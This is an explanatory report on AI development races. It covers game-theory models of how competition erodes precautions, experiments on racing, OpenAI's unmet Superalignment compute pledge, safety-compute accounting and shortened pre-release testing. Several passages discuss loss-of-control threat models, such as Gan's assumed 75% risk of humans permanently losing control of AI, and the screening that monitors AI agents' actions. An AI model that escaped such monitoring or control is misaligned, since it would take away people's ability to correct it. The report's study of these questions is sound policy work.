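- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
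- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team has the same enmity, *e*, towards the others. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. At zero enmity a team doesn't mind who wins, and at full enmity it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

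Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can still win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore overtake whenever

$$s - D > (1-e)s, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

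So the leader can stay ahead with safety of at most *D*/*e*, or with complete safety if that fraction is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, its rival could win with safety just under 0.7. Winning would be worth almost 0.7 to the rival, and letting the leader win only 0.5, so the rival would overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6. The rival would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, and since letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, it has no reason to overtake. The probability of disaster is 40%. At full enmity, the rival gains nothing from the leader's success and would give up all its precautions to prevent it. The leader then has to lower its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the probability of disaster is 70%.

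The leader in this example would choose complete safety if it were alone, but it takes risks because the other team is close behind and willing to take more. Small leads are therefore more dangerous than large ones, and Google's lead after Gemini 3 was probably small, since it disappeared within months.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

With more teams, the best two are usually closer together. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). When μ is smaller than *e*, the overall probability of disaster is therefore

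$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
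| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in all these cases. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than it does here. Then only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

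Surprisingly, the model finds that development is safest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has to give up most of its precautions, while a team that knows nothing chooses one level of precaution to suit every possible gap. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs now publish their models' scores on the same benchmarks, which probably puts them closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities. The model covers only knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't imply that labs should keep everything secret. Knowing how careful a rival is could well reassure people.

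The model also suggests how conflict inside a lab could affect everyone else. A split that creates a new competitor adds a team to the race, and may add enmity if the new team's founders left angry. But every team in the model chooses its safety level by the same calculation, so the model can't represent a group that leaves because it cares more about safety than the rest of the lab.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *AI races*, an unpublished paper, argues that companies are unlikely to race all the way to the bottom because all of them have better options. In the model above, for example, two equally capable teams at full enmity would drop all their precautions, and each would get nothing. If they instead tossed a coin to decide who drops out, the winner could take every precaution, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. This deal would be hard to enforce, because the loser would be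 better off continuing to race.

### Short races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, rather than Armstrong and colleagues' single race for one prize. Developers split a market's sales in each round and compete for a much larger prize at the end. A developer that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing well.

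In a short race the final prize matters far more than sales, so the comparison is easy. Two careful developers can each expect half the prize. Two careless ones can also expect half, but they get it sooner, which Han and colleagues count as making it *s* times as valuable, and they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off being careful if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

But a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Against a field that is half careful and half careless, a careful developer expects a quarter of the prize on average, and a careless one expects three quarters of it multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Care is then the better choice only if

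$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers are careful out of self-interest. Below 33%, they all do better by hurrying. Between the two thresholds, they hurry even though all of them would gain if everyone were careful. Han and colleagues think regulation helps in this range. They count only the developers' own gains and losses, so a public that bears part of the damage could reasonably want more care even when the risk is well below 33%.

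With more developers in the race, they rush against their common interest over a wider range of risk levels. Even a very high risk no longer makes them all careful, because at least one careless developer is likely to be in the race and win it.

### Racing for something that isn't worth winning

Uncertainty normally gives investors a reason to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the United States and China are instead speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in a global catastrophe.

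In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving artificial general intelligence is negative, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

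In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it arrives safer or more dangerous depends on that same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the technology safer, because each firm has room to spend on both speed and safety, while above it they make the technology more dangerous. A shortage of computing power could therefore help or hurt safety, and nobody has measured whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

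Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful about promises. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 that promised complete safety would lose to a rival with safety just under 0.7. The probability of disaster would fall to about 30%, but the leader wouldn't make the promise because it would do worse than without it. The models' results probably differ because a tiny advantage decides the race in the older model, while speed only improves a firm's chances in the newer one.

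### Paying people to race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 token each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

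The winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round game, calculated from these rules.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
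| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the opponent never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a careful opponent, and it does the player little harm even at the highest risk. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe, they do very badly at the 60% and 90% risk levels. So the game contains the conflict that the theorists describe.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people with a greater taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. A group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added after seeing the early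 results, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant by the usual test.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Such exploratory findings deserve less trust, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance. In their fullest analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with a coefficient of 0.607. This is on a logarithmic scale, and it means that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. (Strictly, this applies to a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average.)

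The paper's title refers to a different, much weaker finding. Only when both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each step further behind they were, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate cases by what players had just chosen, players who were behind weren't more likely to choose Unsafe.

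The evidence that players copied each other is better but not conclusive. The researchers had registered a different statistical method, which allows each pair its own tendency to choose Unsafe. That method gives a coefficient of 0.282, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%, but the result just misses significance. Since players were matched at random, pairs probably became alike by influencing each other. The smaller figure therefore doesn't rule out an effect from opponents, but it makes it less certain that players were responding to the opponent's last move.

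The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor and there was no comparison group playing alone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize, but few of those studied a repeated race to develop a technology.

The game also differs from a lab's situation in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller in labs. An Unsafe choice could ruin only the player who made it, whereas a dangerous model could harm millions of people who had no say. Some executives would be more careful with other people's lives than with £2 of their own, and some would be less careful. Unsafe also paid more in every round, so some players may have chosen it for the tokens without thinking about the race. Labs also have lawyers, boards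 and employees who may object to unsafe choices. The experiment makes it more plausible that one lab's carelessness spreads to others, but the size of the effect among anonymous players is a poor guide to its size among companies.

### Rushed protein structures

Field evidence from another race comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers compete to publish first, usually can't see how far along their competitors are, and can improve their results by taking longer. They also have to deposit each structure in a public database, which scores how well it fits the experimental data. These scores gave Hill and Stein an objective measure of quality that the researchers can't manipulate, which is very hard to find in AI.

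They couldn't assign competition at random. Instead they estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, using facts such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Important proteins should attract more teams. From a sample of 20,434 structures, they compared those at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th:

| | Difference for the more important proteins |
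|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race with another team | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, or 11% |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A drop of 0.7 standard deviations is large enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

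Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of why work on important proteins was worse. When Hill and Stein controlled for the protein's size and complexity, the effect on quality shrank by only about 10%. The same researcher also did worse work on important proteins than on unimportant ones, though the difference in speed was too uncertain in that comparison to support a conclusion. The best comparison is with publicly funded scientists whose job was to solve many different structures, and who cared less about publishing first. Importance was less strongly associated with poor quality in their work, which is what we would expect if racing is part of the cause. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields. Those who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

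A rise from 6% to 10% in the chance of a race seems too small to explain such a large drop in quality. Hill and Stein would reply that they count only races that appear in the database, while scientists respond to the competition they fear. That is reasonable, but some of the drop may have other causes.

Scientists racing to publish protein structures cut corners for a fairly small prize. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that the team that loses a race gets about 21% fewer citations. An AI lab that expects the winner to take most of a market has a much stronger reason to hurry. But it also has more reason to be careful, because a faulty model can lose it customers, while scientists rarely suffer much for publishing a poor structure.

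The damage in biology was also mostly reversible, since later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work. This cost about $120,000 for a typical structure and somewhere between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. A lab can likewise fix many faults in an AI model in the next version, but the race models are about failures that leave no chance to try again.

### When competition could make AI safer

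Companies also compete on reliability. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants one that doesn't invent figures or delete records, and it can switch suppliers after a bad experience. A widely reported failure can cost a lab far more in lost sales than it would have spent on testing, and the people harmed may sue. On this view, a lab with no competitors would have less reason to be careful, because its customers couldn't go elsewhere.

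Han and colleagues' model supports this for long races. When the final prize is far off, sales matter most, and a developer loses a round's sales if people discover that its product is unsafe. In their main example, careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, and precautions cost a quarter of the market's value in each round. Their payoffs imply that even if carelessness never caused a setback, care would be the better choice against an even mix of careful and careless developers once people caught about 49% of careless products in each round. If carelessness also had a 40% chance of ending in a ruinous setback, catching 25% would be enough. Developers can even become more careful than is good for them as a group. In a short race, getting caught matters little because the developer loses some sales but not the prize.

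Frontier labs seem to be in both kinds of race at once. Anthropic, for example, depends on customers who trust Claude, but it is also racing to get its models to speed up their own development. If Anthropic's managers think a decisive advantage is two years away, they will behave as though the race is short, even if it turns out to last for decades.

Customers can also punish developers only for problems they notice and care about. Someone who uses a model to write code will soon notice its mistakes, but may never learn that it gives a stranger useful advice on building a weapon. They may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Competition is therefore likely to improve reliability more than it improves protection for people who aren't customers.

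Liability could fill that gap, but damages would have to be very large. Suppose a lab gains $200 million by releasing a model a month early, the early release adds a 2% chance of serious harm, and victims could prove the lab was responsible half the time. The lab would expect to pay damages for 1% of such releases, so the damages would have to exceed $20 billion before waiting was cheaper. A company as valuable as Anthropic could probably survive paying that much. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and the threat of a lawsuit deters less once the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

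Competition would make labs more careful overall only if managers cared more about continuing sales than about a final prize, outsiders discovered carelessness quickly, and the people harmed could either leave or sue a company that could pay. These conditions are fairly realistic for everyday faults in products that labs sell. They are much less so for rare disasters, or for models that customers never test because a lab uses them only internally to speed up its own research.

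## What happens to safety research when it must bid for computing power?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to take some of its safety research out of the competition for chips. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged that over four years the effort would get a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date". Ten months later it closed the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to that share, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024).

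A team like Superalignment is at a disadvantage when it competes for compute. A group that improves the flagship model can show better scores or higher sales within a quarter or two, while Superalignment was studying systems that didn't exist yet. Its greatest success would have been a disaster that didn't happen, and competitors and the public would have shared the benefit. A guaranteed share of compute should spare this kind of work from competing on short-term results, but only if everyone agrees on what the guarantee means.

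### How much was 20%?

OpenAI never settled how to calculate the share, one of Kahn's sources said. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The table shows how much these readings differ in a hypothetical case where the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year and OpenAI's total compute then tripled every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity did grow about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. In the last row, the pledge is a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time, which the words "to date" seem to rule out.

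| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total | Share of all OpenAI's compute over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of all compute each year | 20 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The totals differ 40-fold. Under the first reading, executives could have given the team 1% of compute in its first year and still said they were on schedule. The words "to date" also made the pledge much smaller than it sounded. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 amount was little more than 1% of the 2025 total.

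OpenAI gave another interpretation in the summer of 2024, when it told US senators that it had committed the 20% to safety work across the whole company and was keeping the commitment. Sam Altman posted the same claim on X. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced a new team and dedicated the compute to that team's effort. It would also let OpenAI count almost anything it does for safety, including routine tests of ChatGPT. Outsiders would need a breakdown of OpenAI's compute to check the company's claim.

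### The refused requests

In practice Superalignment had an ordinary quarterly budget and had to make "flex" requests for anything extra. Kahn's sources said that leaders routinely turned these down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The news site OODA Loop carried a similar account from a team member, who said that leaders often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person could be one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

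OpenAI's refusals are better evidence against it than its failure to provide the full 20%, because the team was asking for much less than that, and the refusals don't depend on how anyone reads the pledge. OpenAI could fairly have argued that the team was too small to use its full share. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the company had the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that would have been about 800 chips for each member of a team of around 25.

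It is less clear that OpenAI treated safety research worse than other research. Nobody has reported how often leaders refused flex requests from other teams, and the "fierce conflict" Wojciech Zaremba described over compute for the first reasoning model suggests that capabilities researchers had to compete for chips too. Superalignment's case differed because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a share of its compute.

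The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, though no one can know whether they would have worked.

### The team loses its sponsor

Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, never returned to work after the board crisis of November 2023. Some reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work. They thought he had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Research on budgets would predict trouble for a team that lost such a sponsor, and five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse from then on.

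One source disagreed about the timing and said the problems had been there from the start. Both accounts could be true if the problems began early and got worse. But if the dissenter is right, losing Sutskever can't be the main explanation, because even in the summer of 2023, when he was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, he couldn't get the team what OpenAI had promised. When nobody can measure whether a guarantee is being met, a team has to argue for its chips like any other.

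Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. The shortage was one grievance within a wider disagreement, so more computing power might have delayed his resignation but wouldn't have changed the company's priorities.

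OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. More safety researchers left over the following months, and by late August Fortune (2024) had listed Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, co-founder John Schulman and five others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit earlier, thought the resignations had decimated OpenAI's research on the safety of future, more powerful systems. He said he had quit because he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, but the others may have had different reasons.

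Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously, but unlike researchers who leave to promote a start-up, they had something to lose by talking. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to claw back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied on X, thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This is scientifically reasonable, since researchers can learn things from a real model that they can't learn from an imagined one. But it also favours the safety work that a company needs to release its next product, and that work can get resources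 without a guarantee. The part of the reply that Kahn quoted didn't address the refused requests.

### Why safety compute is hard to count

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that the public be able to see how frontier labs allocate their compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a first set of figures for the company. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures while working inside the company.

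The 6% amounts to more chips than the 20% that OpenAI promised. At the end of 2025, 6% of Anthropic's estimated research compute was equivalent to 36,000 to 48,000 H100s, while a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was equivalent to about 20,000. These are rough figures for different companies at different times, but they illustrate how the amount of compute can grow even as its share of the total falls.

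Safety research's share of computing power can also change while the amount it uses stays the same. If safety teams use 6 of a lab's 100 units and the lab adds 50 more for a new training run, their share falls from 6% to 4%. The share in a single week is therefore weak evidence of the share over a whole year.

Safety's reported share of compute also depends on how a lab counts work that advances both safety and capability. Leike helped develop InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and research on making models follow users' instructions makes them both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, which makes its safety figure conservative. Suppose that another 10% of its research compute was of this kind. Safety's share would then be 6% by Anthropic's rule, 11% if it split such work evenly, and 16% if it counted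 all of it as safety. A lab that wanted to look careful could use the last method to report a higher share without changing its research.

Some safety research needs little compute. Someone who studies how a released model behaves, for example, may only have to ask it several thousand questions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's point that safety research usually takes less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't measure the total effort. But a low share could also mean that projects which need a lot of compute never start, as Superalignment's members said of theirs.

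A figure for research compute may also leave out the chips a lab uses every day to prevent harm. Anthropic screens its AI agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion of their decisions and found that the screening system had blocked about one in 47,000. Screening on that scale presumably takes a lot of compute, but it is closer to inference than to research.

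Publications offer another measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes a project that collected the titles of labs' research outputs and used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate how likely each was to be about safety. This avoids relying on a lab's own accounts, but the results aren't directly comparable across labs, because Google DeepMind's index of papers is much more complete than the selection of posts on OpenAI's or Anthropic's websites. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, so safety is probably a larger share of their published research than of all the research they do.

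### What more safety compute might buy

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what would happen if a regulator made a lab give more compute to safety research. It covers an imagined 18 months in which AI progresses from automating all of a lab's coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task. In the baseline, called "full speed", the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Under this split, humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during those 18 months in the model.

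That probability is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy ideas from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. The model can show what follows from such a risk, but it provides no evidence that the risk is real.

The danger in the model has two parts. Some risk builds up with every month that the lab has a powerful model, and some comes with every step up in capability, however quickly the lab takes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds from then on. If *H* is the total of these risks over the 18 months, then the probability of catastrophe is

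$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Halving *H* would bring the probability down to 50%.

Gan assumes that a lab gets half of its safety learning without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety, *s*:

$$\text{speed of learning, relative to the baseline} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

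Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Suppose that the extra compute comes from customers, and that the regulator won't let them lose more than 11.5% of the value of their service over the period. That value also grows with the square root of compute, so customers' share can fall from 45% to 35.2%. Safety research gets the difference, which raises its share to 14.8%. If the lab keeps these shares throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

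Using the compute early works better. The best plan that takes compute only from customers gives safety research more than a third of all compute at the start, then brings its share back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This lowers the probability to 51% for the same total loss to customers. Early knowledge reduces all later risks, and customers lose less when compute is taken at the start, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them then. By this reasoning, leaving most of the compute to the fourth year would have been one of the worst ways to keep OpenAI's pledge. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, a similar plan lowers it to 14%.

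### Who should give up the chips?

The extra compute could come from capability research instead. Each percentage point taken from it delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also leaves the lab exposed to the monthly risk for longer. With Gan's numbers, the gain in safety knowledge outweighs the added exposure, and a point taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

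Customers pay for the delay too, because better models reach them later. How much they lose depends on what happens to the chips that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. Gan compares the risk that each source removes for every unit of service that customers lose:

| | Compute from customers | Compute from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips at once | 0.084 | 0.062 |
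| Customers can use none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 |

It is better to take the compute from customers now if they can use all the freed chips, because any delay would keep a large improvement from them. If they can't use any, delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up compute as well. The better choice changes when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute after the period ends.

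This result is fragile because it depends on how the lab initially divides its compute and on how quickly customers tire of extra service, a rate that Gan assumed. If more than about 64% of the compute starts in capability research, slowing that research is the cheaper choice no matter how much compute customers could use. Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts suggest it is above that threshold, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users. Without them the share is about two thirds, which is barely above the threshold and still includes safety research and the staff's everyday use of Claude, so Anthropic could be on either side.

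The model leaves out bidding. It has one lab with no aims of its own, and it represents competitors only through a rule that no advance may arrive more than 12 months late. The benefit also depends on the danger ending after 18 months. In a version where the danger continues, a plan with constant shares still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Gan tested how much risk a regulator would add by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research had no effect on capabilities, this added at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety research also made AI systems more capable, not knowing this in advance could add 5.9 points. The regulator therefore most needs to know whether safety research also improves capabilities, which is the distinction labs find hardest to draw in their accounts. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% relied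 on best-effort labels.

### Setting a minimum share

Several proposals would require or urge labs to give safety a fixed share of their resources, but they apply their percentages to different totals. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could set a safety minimum of perhaps 25% of a lab's total compute. The table converts each figure to a share of total compute, assuming that all research takes 55%, as in Gan's baseline, and that labs divide money and compute in the same proportions.

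| Figure or proposal | Share for safety | Share of what | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Research compute | About 3% |
| Gan's baseline | 5% | All compute | 5% |
| Gan's plan with constant shares | 14.8% | All compute | About 15% |
| Bengio, Hinton and others | At least a third | Research and development budgets | About 18% |
| AI Futures Project | 25%, after starting at about 5% | All compute | 25% |

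The last two proposals differ by more than the gap between 18% and 25%. Bengio and Hinton would spend a third of research budgets on safety, leaving two thirds for everything else. The AI Futures Project would give 25% of compute to safety and 70% to outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research. Its proposal is mainly meant to slow AI down, and its example starts once AI can fully automate software engineering.

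Any minimum gives labs a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. Researchers at Ai2 marked every job as urgent because doing so had no downside for them, and a lab that has to reach 25% could relabel much of its research in the same way. A regulator would struggle to prove that the labels were wrong, since the lab knows far more about its projects and many of them do serve both safety and other goals.

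To discourage labs from using safety compute for capability research, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish the code and results of everything they run on it, with limited exceptions. A lab that used those chips for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mostly have to check that the lab had published the work, which is easier than deciding what counts as safety research.

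Publication could make the research less useful, though. Labs wouldn't want to run experiments on their best models' code if competitors could then read it, and safety research on older or simpler systems may miss the problems that matter. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the minimum at about 5%, which is low enough to be acceptable even if labs effectively spent all of that compute on capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions for sensitive code, and the government would raise the minimum only after the arrangement had produced real safety research. Labs could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

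The group also doubts fixed shares because they slow progress mostly in the early stages. It would rather have the extra time later, when more capable AI could help. It would eventually prefer a legal limit on the risk each company may take. But assessors would have to judge that risk under pressure from companies to find little of it, whereas an auditor can check a fixed share by counting chips. Even if a minimum share were well enforced, safety researchers would still compete with one another for the computing power it set aside, and a lab's leaders could give most of that power to work that helps their next release.

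## Has competition shortened testing and reduced disclosure?

A lab can postpone much of its safety research, but it has to test a new model shortly before release, when every week of delay gives competitors a chance to get ahead. Testers check, for example, whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. The lab usually publishes the results in a system card, which Google calls a model card. If competition makes labs less careful, shorter tests and missing or less detailed cards should be among the easiest signs for outsiders to spot.

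### What would count as evidence

Frontier labs are under competitive pressure nearly all the time, so almost any lapse will coincide with some. Anyone who blames competition for a particular lapse needs answers to four questions:

- What pressure was the lab under at the time?
- What did the lab do differently from before?
- Do insiders or documents connect the change to the pressure?
- What else could explain it?

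Testing and disclosure are separate issues, because a lab can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or rush its tests and publish a long report.

### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for safety. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply its new rules for testing for catastrophic risks. The testers had one week, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. Before the tests began, the company had invited employees to a launch party.

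OpenAI's spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, said that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team was rethinking its approach. The team had prepared by holding dry runs and booking human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, the company would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

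Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI compressed the tests. The fallback made this less dangerous, because the company could keep its launch date without releasing a model that had done badly. But the date was still firm, since even an alarming result would have changed only which version OpenAI launched. The advisers due to review the results had to accept in advance that they would have little time.

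The link to competition is weaker. None of the people quoted named a competitor or explained why OpenAI's leaders had chosen May, and a company without competitors can also set a launch date and refuse to move it. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February, had noticed a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. His account suggests the problem predated GPT-4o, but it also concerns deadlines rather than competition. Competition is a plausible reason for the deadlines, but nobody has documented it in this case.

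### From months to days

OpenAI said it would allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk. Eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, said they had been given only days to evaluate new models instead of the usual several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a ZDNET article. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Financial Times report, so they aren't independent evidence.

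The financial news summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) links the shorter tests to OpenAI's desire to keep its competitive edge, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. These accounts link testing to competition more directly than anyone did for GPT-4o, but they rely on what people told reporters. An internal schedule showing that OpenAI cut a test after a competitor's announcement would be much stronger evidence.

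OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. Automation could explain some of the change, but to cut testing from 26 weeks to one without dropping anything, it would have to remove about 96% of the time. If people still had to do a tenth of the original work at the original pace, that part alone would take about two and a half weeks.

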